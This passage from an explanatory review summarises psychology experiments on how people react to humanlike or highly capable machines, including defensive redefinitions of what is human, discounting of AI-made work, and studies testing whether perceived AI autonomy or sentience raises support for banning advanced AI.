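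People also differ in how strongly they react to a robot that seems to have a mind. *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024) reports two experiments, with 391 and 617 participants, in which a robot was described either as a simple tool or as able to think and feel. Describing it as able to think and feel increased aversion more in people who already disliked robots, and less in people who enjoyed complex technology.

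The researchers had also expected monotheistic believers to be especially disturbed by a robot with a humanlike mind, because their religions give humans a special place in creation. The results were mixed, so they only weakly support the idea that the aversion comes from defending human status.

### Losing to a machine and still wanting to use it

If a machine's superior ability threatens people, they might avoid it. Grundke tested this in two further experiments in which people worked alongside a machine and then learned which of them had done better.

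In the first experiment, 104 students solved word puzzles with a NAO robot over a video call, in five one-minute rounds. The better performer would get preference in a draw for 25 euros. The students then received false feedback, assigned at random, that either the robot or they themselves had contributed most of the correct answers. Afterwards they rated statements such as "Soon, this robot will have higher status at work than I will have".

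Students who thought they had lost scored 3.64 on this seven-point scale of status threat, compared with 2.56 for those who thought they had won, a large difference of almost nine-tenths of a standard deviation. But losing did not make them less willing to interact with the robot, and students who felt more threatened were somewhat more willing (a correlation of 0.22).

The second experiment replaced NAO with a simulated AI that had no body, to check whether the robot's friendly looks had produced this result. Among 589 German adults, losing raised status threat from 2.39 to 2.96, a smaller increase than in the first experiment. This time losing also raised willingness to interact, from 4.12 to 4.79, and threat and willingness again rose together (0.27).

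The main reason seems to be usefulness. A machine that had just won looked much more useful than one that had lost (5.25 against 3.64), and perceived usefulness correlated with willingness to interact (0.68). A rough calculation from the dissertation's correlations suggests that the puzzling link between threat and willingness falls by about half, from 0.27 to about 0.13, when perceived usefulness is held constant. The rest of the link still needs an explanation.

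People do not seem to find the threat itself attractive. Those with a more positive attitude toward AI before the experiment felt less threatened (−0.24) and were more willing to interact with the machine (0.34).

NAO also appeared in the film experiment, where the claim that robots outperform humans did not make it more threatening. Students did feel threatened in Grundke's experiment, where the same model of robot beat them personally. Many people may not mind hearing that machines beat "humans" at chess but react when a machine beats them at something they are supposed to be good at. The two studies measured different things, however. Status threat concerns a person's rank at work, which a more talented human colleague could also endanger, and Grundke did not include a human rival for comparison.

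These experiments show that people can feel threatened by a machine and still want its help, at least when little is at stake. Average status threat stayed below the middle of the scale even among participants who lost, and losing a word puzzle did not put anyone's job at risk. People who are willing to use a machine may still support rules on it.

### How much each feature reveals about danger

People can learn little from humanlike skin about how much harm a robot could do, except that the robot might pass for a person. Ability is more informative, because a machine that outperforms workers can replace them and people can misuse one with dangerous skills. Autonomy affects whether people can stop a machine, but its reliability as a warning sign depends on which systems actually cause harm. Apparent feelings are more informative than skin but less so than ability. They don't give a machine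 new ways to injure anyone, but a user who believes a chatbot cares may trust it too much.

People who fear a robot more after learning that it can disregard commands may be reasoning well. But if they are more afraid of the more humanlike of two robots that supposedly have the same abilities, something other than ability must explain the difference. That difference was 0.63 points of realistic threat in the film experiment, and it is better evidence of distorted judgment than anything in the autonomy experiment. The comparison is still imperfect, because deception is a reasonable worry about androids.

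### Which results extend to language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of this account on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tests cover ability and apparent feelings better than autonomy, and most do not measure distinctiveness threat directly.

The research on ability mainly concerns professional identity. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption* surveyed psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service about generative AI. Threat to professional identity was related to whether they intended to use it, even after the analysis accounted for usefulness, ease of use and social influence. But adding threat to the model raised the share of variation in intention it explained only from 78.3% to 78.7%. As in the word-puzzle experiments, people could find AI both useful and threatening, and the threat made little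 practical difference.

*Perceived generative AI teaching intelligence and pre-service teachers' professional identity* applies similar reasoning to trainee teachers, who may wonder whether their expertise is still distinctive if AI can plan lessons, explain material and give feedback. A trainee could worry about this without feeling that humans as a group are losing anything. Neither study repeats the film experiment with language models that vary in ability and humanlike appearance, and nobody else appears to have done so.

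Pauketat and colleagues have tested the effects of autonomy and sentience in experiments about AI. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* argues, much like the situational control argument, that students may feel they are losing control over their futures when they find AI systems hard to understand, predict or influence. No study seems to have tested autonomy more directly by presenting the same language-model agent as either able or unable to disregard its user's instructions. Such a test would be easier to run now than when researchers had to rely on films of imaginary robots.

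Findings on apparent feelings are less alarming than those from the robot experiments. *When AI feels more human* recorded 41 complaints from ChatGPT users that overly robotic replies disturbed them. One participant said the chatbot's expressions of understanding felt cold. *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?* tested a virtual doctor based on a language model and found only weak links between eeriness and users' experience. The correlation between eeriness and how competent the doctor seemed was −0.19, which was not statistically significant. These users may have wanted more warmth from the machine, whereas the uncanny valley of mind predicts they would want less.

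The two sets of results may be compatible. People can want a chatbot to sound warm without wanting it to have feelings, and participants in the robot experiments were told that the machine really could feel. *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on human reactions to AI, describes evidence that chatbots can seem eerie when they impersonate a real person, even if they are friendly and empathetic. The eeriness did not appear in the same scenario when the chatbot said that it was based on a language model. Disclosure should not have removed the eeriness if humanlike warmth were the cause, so the unease in that case probably had more to do with deception.

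## Redefining the human and discounting the machine

A person who is uneasy because a machine seems too humanlike can ease that discomfort by changing how they see humans or the machine. Suppose a chatbot writes a moving poem for someone who thinks only people can do that. The reader can decide that humans are special because they can love somebody enough to write a poem, rather than because they can write one. The reader can also decide that the poem isn't very good. Either conclusion restores the reader's sense of a boundary between humans and machines.

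Experiments have found signs of both reactions. There is much less evidence that either one makes people less afraid.

### Choosing different traits

Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory describes several ways a group can keep a good opinion of itself after losing a comparison. One is to compete harder, but when that looks hopeless, members can turn to social creativity, which means comparing the groups on something else or changing how much the original comparison matters. For example, a school that always loses at football can take pride in its orchestra or decide that football is unimportant.

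Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, applied this idea to machines after an AI program defeated a human champion at the board game Go. A preliminary study found that the defeat threatened people's sense of humans as rational and refined. In three further studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more inclined than a control group to see traits such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as ones in which humans surpass machines. In a fourth study, people who felt that humans were losing their distinctiveness in the threatened traits placed more value on the other traits.

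None of this requires a false belief. Humans were more emotionally responsive than a Go program, and the comparison may only have reminded people of that.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) ran a larger set of studies, with 5,111 participants in all, and called the result the "AI Effect". They first needed to know which traits people thought machines lacked. As Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on 20 attributes. They rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for half of them and large for the rest:

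- **Shared with AI:** logic, language and communication; memory, calculation and prediction; following rules; and picking up faces, sounds and temperatures.
- **Distinctive to humans:** love, happiness and desires; beliefs, morality and spirituality; culture and relationships; and a personality and a sense of humor.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. People who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to give lower ratings to the shared attributes, such as logic, but they rated these as highly as the other readers did.

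The shift may have been small. An experiment with about 400 people in each group has a good chance of detecting a difference of only a fifth of a standard deviation.

The later experiments tested other explanations. One examined whether the effect came from thinking about any nonhuman thing in human terms, and another examined whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last experiment, the researchers only mentioned that AI was advancing, and the ratings of distinctive attributes still rose.

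The article may also have changed the comparison people had in mind. When asked what is essential to being human just after reading about AI, people may instead answer what separates humans from AI. They could do this without feeling threatened. But this change in comparison would also lead people to rate logic and language lower after reading about AI than after reading about trees, which have neither, and they did not. The comparison may still explain part of the result.

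Santoro and Monin note in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Some of the distinctively human attributes look less distinctive now, since a chatbot can joke and keep up a consistent personality, and some people say they have relationships with one. If people keep choosing traits that machines lack, the list should shrink toward those hardest to observe from outside, such as feeling love.

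### Does thinking become less human?

Santoro and Monin found that people rate the traits machines lack as more important to being human, but don't rate the traits machines have as less important. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025), which covers three Chinese experiments with 920 participants, reports that people do rate the traits machines have as less important.

In the first experiment, one group of participants read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. A second group read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little agency, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated seven abilities, such as planning and thought, on a scale from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans").

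| What participants read | Perceived agency of robots (1–7) | Agency as essential (1 = for robots, 7 = for humans) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots have high agency | 5.18 | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 4.41 | 5.01 |
| Robots have low agency | 3.06 | 5.20 |

The first group's essentiality ratings were reliably lower than those of the other two groups, by about half a standard deviation. The second experiment again compared high and low agency and found the same pattern. Ratings of experience did not change.

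The response scale makes this result hard to interpret. Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT can plan may reasonably conclude that planning is now essential to robots, and so answer closer to the robots' end of the scale even if they think planning is as important to humans as ever. Every group's average also stayed above the midpoint of 4, so people still tended to consider agency more essential to humans than to robots.

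The researchers explain the conflict with Santoro and Monin differently. They argue that the earlier study used abilities that people had long seen machines perform, such as computation and detecting sounds, so their importance had little room left to fall. That explanation fits some of the items, but Santoro and Monin's shared list also included logic, language, memory and communication. The response scale is a simpler explanation, because Santoro and Monin asked only about humans.

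The evidence that distinctiveness threat drives the change is also modest. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* measured this threat in its second experiment, using three questions from Ferrari and colleagues. Participants who read about high-agency robots scored 5.10, while the others scored 4.09. But in the mediation analysis, threat accounted for only about 0.08 of the 0.42-point drop in agency ratings, or roughly a fifth.

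The third experiment tried to vary the threat directly. All participants read about advances in robotics. One group then read that robots' behavior was enough to show humanlike agency, while the other read that it was not, because the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. The first group felt much more threatened and rated agency as slightly less human, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Because the two texts also made opposite claims about whether robots have agency, the experiment does not separate the effect of feeling threatened from the effect of the belief that produces the feeling.

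### Whether redefinition helps

Redefining the human can affect which skills people choose to develop. PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* describes experiments in which people who read about the threat of automation emphasized their creativity more than their technical or social skills. Science and engineering students close to graduation were more likely to choose training courses in creativity over technical ones. Professional graphic designers also became more interested in creative training when they believed that automation threatened their field. These choices could be a defense of human status or ordinary career planning by people who expect creative work to last longer.

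There is some evidence that emphasizing other human traits makes the threat easier to bear. In *Combating Identity Threat of Machine*, people under high identity threat did better on intellectual tasks if they had first affirmed human attributes other than intellect. Affirmation did not help in this way when the threat was low. This suggests that affirmation protected people from some effect of the threat, though task performance does not measure fear.

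Other people seem to respond to AI by accepting a smaller gap between humans and machines. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone asked 133 people about their own minds and about human uniqueness, before and after showing them ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions. According to a summary by pilyoung, in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, people afterwards gave higher ratings to their own capacities to act and feel but rated the human mind as less unique, which may mean they defended themselves more readily than humanity as a whole.

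In *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. On a scale from 0 to 10, the adolescents rated agency at 8.41 for humans and 4.63 for AI, and experience at 8.69 for humans and 2.71 for AI. Those who used AI more saw smaller gaps between humans and AI, mainly because they rated AI higher. Using AI may have changed their minds, or adolescents who already thought of AI as humanlike may have been keener to use it.

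### When humanlike machines make people seem less human

Redefining what it means to be human protects the standing of humans. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) reports the opposite effect, in which a humanlike machine lowers people's opinion of other people.

Kim and McGill explain this effect through assimilation, a tendency for judgments of similar things to move closer together. Someone who has just thought about a politician caught in a scandal, for example, may trust politicians in general less. Kim and McGill argue that a machine with apparent feelings can likewise enter a person's idea of what humans are like. Since people still attribute less of a mind to machines than to humans, including the machine lowers the average, and people see humans as slightly less human.

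In their first experiment, 195 people each watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Everyone read the same description of its role in search and rescue. They then considered three proposals from employers: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in capsule rooms, and making warehouse staff wear wristbands that track every movement.

People who had watched the robot dance rated it as having more of a mind than the other group did (3.29 against 2.81 on a seven-point scale). They also supported the proposals more (3.04 against 2.64), though support was low in both groups and the difference for the wristbands alone was not reliable. Few viewers probably thought Atlas had feelings, since even the dancing robot scored only 1.76 for experience.

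Dancing and parkour differ in many ways, but Kim and McGill found the same pattern when all participants read about the same product, a smart mirror for home workouts. Participants supported poor working conditions more when the description emphasized the mirror's personal messages and encouragement than when it emphasized accurate measurements (2.89 versus 2.46).

In the second experiment, with 451 people, the effect reversed when the robot was described as having superhuman vision. When Atlas had roughly human abilities, people who saw it dance gave more dehumanizing descriptions of other people than those who saw it do parkour (3.32 against 2.99). Among participants who also read about its infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision, watching the dance led to less dehumanization. Kim and McGill's explanation is that a robot with X-ray vision is too unlike a person to count as part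 of the human category, so people compare humans with it instead, and humans seem more human by contrast.

This is compatible with the film experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, where an android was most threatening when robots could outperform humans, because the abilities were different. Those robots beat people at chess, tennis and other things humans do, so robots and humans could be compared on the same scale. X-ray vision marks a difference in kind because no human can see X-rays.

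Threat does not seem to explain assimilation. The reversal remained when Kim and McGill took perceived threat into account. A threat to self-worth might have increased people's desire for power, but the dancing robot in the first experiment did not. In a later experiment, the effect weakened when the machine had high cognitive ability but no apparent social or emotional ability.

Assimilation can also coexist with the AI Effect. Santoro and Monin asked which traits matter to being human, while Kim and McGill asked how fully other people have them. Someone could become more convinced that warmth is essential to being human while seeing less of it in a warehouse worker.

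### Denying that the machine has the trait

The other defense keeps the definition of the human and lowers the estimate of what machines can do. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, discussed a version he called the "heads in the sand" objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). It holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing thought that few people would say this so openly but that the feeling affected most who considered the question. He expected it to be especially strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and are more likely to base human superiority on it. He did not try to refute the objection, because it expresses a hope rather than an argument, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

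Turing also gave a less psychological explanation for people's doubts about machines. They had seen thousands of machines, nearly all ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and naturally concluded that no machine could ever have a sense of humor, tell right from wrong or fall in love. (All three are close to items on Santoro and Monin's distinctive list.) Anyone can overgeneralize from evidence in this way without feeling threatened. A person who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may underrate today's models for the same reason.

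Experiments that change only the stated author of a work test discounting more directly. In a series of 16 online experiments, researchers asked people to rate creative writing by ChatGPT. In the first, 1,342 Americans read a poem and were told that either ChatGPT or a poet had written it. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it lower for quality, creativity and enjoyment. In the second experiment, the ChatGPT label lowered only enjoyment ratings, while in the third it lowered all three. In the fourth, the label lowered creativity and enjoyment ratings less when the story was about aliens than when it was about humans, but stories about animals showed no such difference.

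The three ratings should be interpreted differently. The words are the same whoever wrote them, so a lower rating for quality looks like discounting. Enjoyment can reasonably depend on the author, just as a letter from a friend means more than an identical letter from a stranger. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes five experiments with more than 1,500 people. In one, visitors at two art museums looked at AI-generated paintings of suffering miners, garment workers and disaster survivors. If people feel less empathy when they believe no artist was moved by the subject, they are not necessarily misjudging the picture.

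There is also some evidence that discounting comes from a belief in human uniqueness. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found that people marked down AI-made art more if they thought creativity was uniquely human. The researchers interpret this as the defense of a shaken worldview. But the result is equally consistent with people simply applying their belief, since anyone who thinks only humans can be creative should give an AI picture a low score for creativity, whether or not the picture bothers them.

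Perceived effort offers another explanation. In the story experiment with human, animal and alien characters, people assumed that ChatGPT had put in less effort. When the researchers held perceived effort constant, the AI label's effect became positive. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (2026) argues similarly that viewers judge art in general partly by imagining how somebody made it, and that AI removes the signs of effort, intention and insight they rely on. It also describes a sense of threat, but as a result of these missing signs.

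Familiarity seems to matter too. *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students* (2026) found less bias among students with more exposure to AI or a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This fits Turing's point about limited evidence, but students who already like AI may seek it out.

People can discount AI even when its work is unlabeled. The full title of *Beauty Is Human* (2026) states that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. A person who reasons this way credits the best AI pictures to humans and only the bad ones to AI. Looking at more art would then do little to correct a low opinion of AI, because the person would attribute the pictures that contradict it to humans.

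A low opinion of AI can be comforting. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) found that people became more confident in their own creative ability when they believed the work they saw came from AI than when they believed it came from another person. This result is consistent with people considering AI a weak rival.

### Human-centered standards for language models

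Similar disputes arise over whether language models really reason or understand. Monin told Simmons that people responded to each advance in AI by saying "it's just mimicry and pattern matching", although humans also learn by imitation and use faulty shortcuts. Computer scientists had noticed this pattern long before and also called it the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it.

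In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two errors in judging AI models. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability in question, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. A model might be able to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair but fail when asked to explain grammar. The other error is to dismiss a successful model because it does not solve the problem as a human would. A program that always adds correctly can add, even if its method is nothing like the one taught in school.

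Despite these errors, some doubts about language models are reasonable. A model can pass a test because its training data contained the answers, and then fail on a slightly different problem. Asking how it passed is a good way to find out whether it will succeed again. People are biased when they treat the human method as the only one that counts, or when they excuse human failures for reasons they wouldn't accept for a machine.

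### Whether believing in human uniqueness makes AI seem safer

Some people reject the idea of humanlike machines in advance. Giger, Piçarra and colleagues (2024), in *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*, measured this attitude in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants. Each statement in the scale begins "Even if ultrasophisticated", followed by a claim about robots: that they will never have consciousness, have morality, feel the same emotions as humans or use language in the same way, or that they will always be mechanical imitations of human beings.

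Agreement was fairly strong. In the second study, 330 people averaged 5.09 on the seven-point scale. They agreed most that a robot will never be considered a human being (5.80) and least that one will never use language as humans do (4.26). The researchers later dropped the first statement for statistical reasons. Women scored higher than men (5.17 versus 4.62).

Discounting means rating a machine lower than the evidence warrants, so a high score alone does not prove it. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and a person may have a considered philosophical or religious reason for thinking machines cannot have it. The language statement is closer to something evidence could settle, and it is also the one people doubted most.

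People who believe in human uniqueness may be less worried about AI, since someone who thinks that a machine can never really plan may not worry that it will pursue plans of its own. This is an inference from studies of other questions. Giger and colleagues compared their scale with attitudes toward robots, religiosity, emotional reactions and similar measures, but not with estimates of how much harm AI might do.

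Their findings give the inference little support, since belief in human uniqueness was associated with more negative attitudes toward robots. Likewise, the students in MacDorman and Entezari's study found androids colder if they believed more strongly in human uniqueness. A person could dislike robots without thinking them dangerous, but these believers do not seem reassured.

The effect of the belief also depends on which traits people think machines lack. Most of the scale's statements concern consciousness, feelings and morality, and a machine needs none of these to cause an accident or take someone's job. A person could therefore agree with every statement and still worry a great deal about AI. Believing that machines will never have morality could even be a reason to worry more. Believing that machines cannot plan, persuade or write software is more likely to lead people to underestimate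 risks.

To test this directly, researchers would first measure people's belief in human uniqueness and then ask them how likely AI is to cause specific harms, such as job losses or a serious accident. They would need separate questions about feelings and abilities. They could also randomly assign people to read a case for or against human uniqueness, to see whether changing the belief changes their estimates of harm.

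### Mathematicians and the value of understanding

A current case in mathematics could be either a defensive redefinition or a good argument. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on September 8, 2026. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Three days later, Terence Tao and colleagues published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

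This is arguably defensive. Mathematicians have long given their greatest rewards for solutions. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, including Navier–Stokes, and did not require that a proof be illuminating. Within days of OpenAI's solution to one of the seven, the medalists were describing solutions as only a proxy. This shift fits the theory of social creativity, and mathematicians are the kind of intellectuals Turing expected to feel the threat strongly.

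The opposing case begins in 1976, when two mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough for any map. The Fields medalist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the resulting controversy had little to do with whether the proof was correct, and that mathematicians wanted a proof people could understand. They therefore held this standard long before it was applied to language models.

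If solutions were a proxy for understanding, mathematicians also have a good reason to change their emphasis now. A person who solved a famous problem usually had to develop new ideas that others could then learn, so rewarding solutions was a convenient way to reward understanding. That reward works less well if AI can produce a correct proof that teaches nobody anything. A sound argument for the change would therefore become more prominent at the same time as a defensive one, so the timing of the declaration is weak evidence of which one motivated it.

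How mathematicians apply the standard is more informative. Someone who sincerely values understanding should be dissatisfied with an obscure proof by a human and give full credit to a clear explanation by an AI. They should also be able to say in advance what an AI would have to do to contribute to understanding, and accept the result if it does. If an AI meets that condition and a critic then changes the goal, for example to the human struggle to understand, the redefinition looks defensive.

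Researchers could test this with a version of the experiments on AI-labeled writing. Half of the mathematicians in the study would first read about AI's recent successes, and all of them would rate the importance of understanding and of solving problems. They would then read clear and obscure proofs, labeled at random as written by a human or an AI, and rate how much each one helped them understand the problem. The proxy argument also predicts that mathematicians would rate understanding as more important after reading the news about AI, so that result alone would not show a defense. Lower ratings for the same clear proof when it carried an AI label would be better evidence, particularly if they came from the mathematicians who had just read the news.

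Tao and colleagues concede in their declaration that AI can solve major problems, so they are not discounting it. Evidence of a defensive motive would not refute the declaration, because mathematicians may feel threatened by AI and still be right that a proof nobody understands leaves part of their work undone.

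## Experiments on whether threat changes support for regulation

To test whether threat changes support for regulation, researchers must make some people feel more threatened than others and then ask everyone about policy. Very few have done this. Złotowski and colleagues came close. They found that people who had watched supposedly autonomous robots were more opposed to robotics research, but someone can oppose research without supporting rules on existing machines.

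The most thorough test is a set of four experiments that Pauketat and colleagues presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, and analyzed answers from 2,702 American adults recruited online. Describing an AI as autonomous made people see AI as slightly more harmful, but it did not measurably increase their support for banning advanced AI. This is limited evidence against a link between threat and support for regulation, because the descriptions changed people's fears so little.

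### An assistant named Corion

All four experiments used Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. Participants read seven statements about Corion and a short story about a breeze that cooled the room.

| Capacity | Corion has it | Corion lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts "completely independently from others in the world". Turned itself on when the breeze came, then gave up its calculations to read about wind and heat. | Can never turn itself on. Stayed off until someone needed a new calculation. |
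| Sentience | Has a wide range of moods and emotions. Felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed happy for the rest of the day. | Has no senses, moods or emotions. Felt nothing when the breeze came. |

Pauketat and colleagues based the descriptions partly on pilot studies with 374 people. People defined autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. The two ideas overlap in ordinary thinking, since people in another pilot study associated free will with both.

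Experiment 1 varied only autonomy and Experiment 2 only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 used all four combinations of the two, so some participants read about a Corion that acted on its own but felt nothing, and others about one that had feelings but could not act on its own. Experiment 4 had about twice as many participants as Experiment 3 and dropped the explicit labels for autonomy and sentience.

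Everyone then read about Corion's workday, which went well until the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working. The experiments also included questions about how people should treat AI, and the story suits those questions. It suits a test of threat less well, because it may have made readers feel sorry for Corion.

The descriptions changed how people saw Corion. In Experiment 1, participants rated the autonomous version 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the other version 12. In Experiment 2, they rated the sentient version 69 for sentience and the other version 6.

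### What the questions on harm and bans measured

Participants answered three questions about how harmful AI is (the Perceived Harm scale) and three about banning advanced AI (the AI Caution scale), all on a scale from 1 to 7. The sample items in the CHI paper match those in a 2021 national survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), so the other items are probably the same too. The survey's harm items are statements that robots and AIs may be harmful "to me personally", to people in the USA, and to future generations. Its policy items are statements of support for global bans on developing sentience in AI, AI-enhanced humans, and robot-human hybrids.

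Neither scale separates realistic from symbolic threat, as Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge in the CHI paper. Someone who agrees that AI may harm future generations could be thinking of unemployment, a machine takeover or a world in which being human no longer seems special. In the AIMS survey, people who saw AI as more threatening were also more supportive of the bans. The survey report suggests equally varied reasons for this, including fears that AI will change society, lower the moral status of humans or endanger human existence.

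People can also support a ban on sentient AI for very different reasons, such as to protect humans from machines, to protect the machines themselves, or to keep feelings unique to living beings. The survey's ban items were partly a response to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called for a moratorium on creating artificial experience to prevent machines from suffering.

The bans are also a poor match for what participants read. Two concern changes to human beings, which have little to do with an office assistant that chooses its own goals. No item covers safety tests, human supervision or an off switch, the rules that someone worried about Corion's independence would most naturally want. The autonomy description could have increased support for such rules without affecting answers about bans.

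### More perceived harm, but no more support for bans

The table shows the effect of each description in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The effects for Experiments 3 and 4 are calculated from the published test statistics, and the table omits the direction of those that were not statistically significant.

| Experiment | Participants | Description | Effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
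|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | +0.28 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | +0.24 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | +0.11 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. The increase was about half a point on the seven-point scale in Experiment 1 and smaller in the later experiments. Support for bans rose by about a quarter of a point in Experiment 1, an increase that could easily be due to chance, and did not change in Experiment 4. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 gave some preliminary evidence that the description raised perceived harm by making Corion seem more autonomous, but no evidence that it affected support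 for bans in the same way.

The results for sentience are less consistent. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4. Weighting each experiment by its number of participants gives an average effect of almost exactly zero. But the difference between the effects in Experiments 2 and 3 is about three times its standard error, which is more than chance would usually produce.

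Pauketat and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when news coverage of AI had changed. The researchers also told participants in Experiment 3 whether Corion was autonomous, while participants in Experiment 2 had to guess. Many seem to have guessed that a sentient Corion was also autonomous, since describing Corion as sentient raised its perceived autonomy by 37 points out of 100.

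That could explain why sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2. It does not explain why sentience also raised support for bans in that experiment, because describing Corion as autonomous did not reliably raise that support in any experiment. One of the three bans concerns sentient AI, so participants may have been reacting to the mention of sentience in that item, but Pauketat and colleagues report consistent results without it. The increase in support has no good explanation and did not appear in two larger experiments, so it is weak evidence that apparent feelings make people want bans.

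Sympathy for AI might also have offset an effect of fear. Both descriptions tended to make people more concerned about how AI is treated, and someone who thinks AI deserves respect may be reluctant to ban it even if it seems dangerous. This is probably not the main reason no effect appeared, because support for the bans in the AIMS survey was unrelated to moral concern for sentient AI.

### How large an effect could the experiments have missed?

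A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. To judge which is more likely here, it helps to estimate how large an effect these experiments should have found if fear increases support for bans.

People who saw more harm in AI were more supportive of bans in all four experiments, with correlations of 0.51, 0.49, 0.45 and 0.58. If perceived harm caused all of this relationship, raising it by one standard deviation would raise support for bans by about half a standard deviation. In Experiment 1, autonomy raised perceived harm by only 0.28 standard deviations, so support for bans should have risen by about 0.14 standard deviations (0.28 × 0.51). The observed increase was 0.12.

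The same calculation gives small expected effects for all three experiments on autonomy. The last column shows the chance that an experiment of that size would produce a statistically significant result if the implied effect were real.

| Experiment | Implied effect on support for bans | Observed effect | 95% margin of error | Chance of detecting the implied effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 × 0.51 = 0.14 | 0.12 | ±0.25 | 21% |
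| 3 | 0.24 × 0.45 = 0.11 | 0.06 in size | ±0.14 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.11 × 0.58 = 0.06 | 0.00 | ±0.10 | 22% |

Even if the correlation is entirely causal, each experiment would probably have missed the implied effect, and all three would have missed it about 43% of the time, so three nonsignificant results are unsurprising. The estimate in Experiment 1 is close to the implied effect, but this is not good evidence of causation because the margin of error is larger than either number.

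Pooling the experiments gives a somewhat stronger test. The implied effect, weighted by sample size, averages about 0.08 standard deviations. The observed average is at most 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.08. The full implied effect is therefore close to the upper limit of the range consistent with the data, and an effect half as large would be well within that range.

The experiments do rule out large effects from reading that one AI sets its own goals. In Experiment 4, any increase in support for bans was probably no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 0.2 points on the seven-point scale.

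Small effects remain possible, and they can matter in politics. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, a shift of 0.06 standard deviations would change about two answers in a hundred, and a shift of 0.1 would change about four.

These limits apply to the effect of reading about Corion. They are much less informative about what would happen if people became a lot more afraid. Perceived harm rose by only 0.11 standard deviations in Experiment 4, so even if fear strongly influenced policy opinions, the answers on bans would barely have changed. The results are compatible with a one-standard-deviation rise in fear causing almost any change in support for bans, including a large increase or decrease.

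### Why the correlations may be misleading

The correlations between perceived harm and support for bans are much stronger than any effect of the descriptions, but they may exaggerate the influence of fear. As in the photograph experiments, causation could run the other way, with support for bans leading people to perceive more harm, or a general dislike of machines could explain both.

The wording adds to the problem because agreeing with any of the six items means taking a negative or cautious view of AI, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on both scales. Random assignment avoids these difficulties.

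The experiments may understate the influence of fear for other reasons. As in the film experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, participants answered questions about robots and AI in general rather than the one machine described. News about a real accident would also be more persuasive than a story about a breeze, and people might hear about it every day for weeks.

The true effect of fear on support for bans probably lies between the estimates from the two kinds of evidence, which are far apart. Neither kind shows how much of any effect comes from distinctiveness threat, because neither the harm scale nor the ban scale measures that threat separately.

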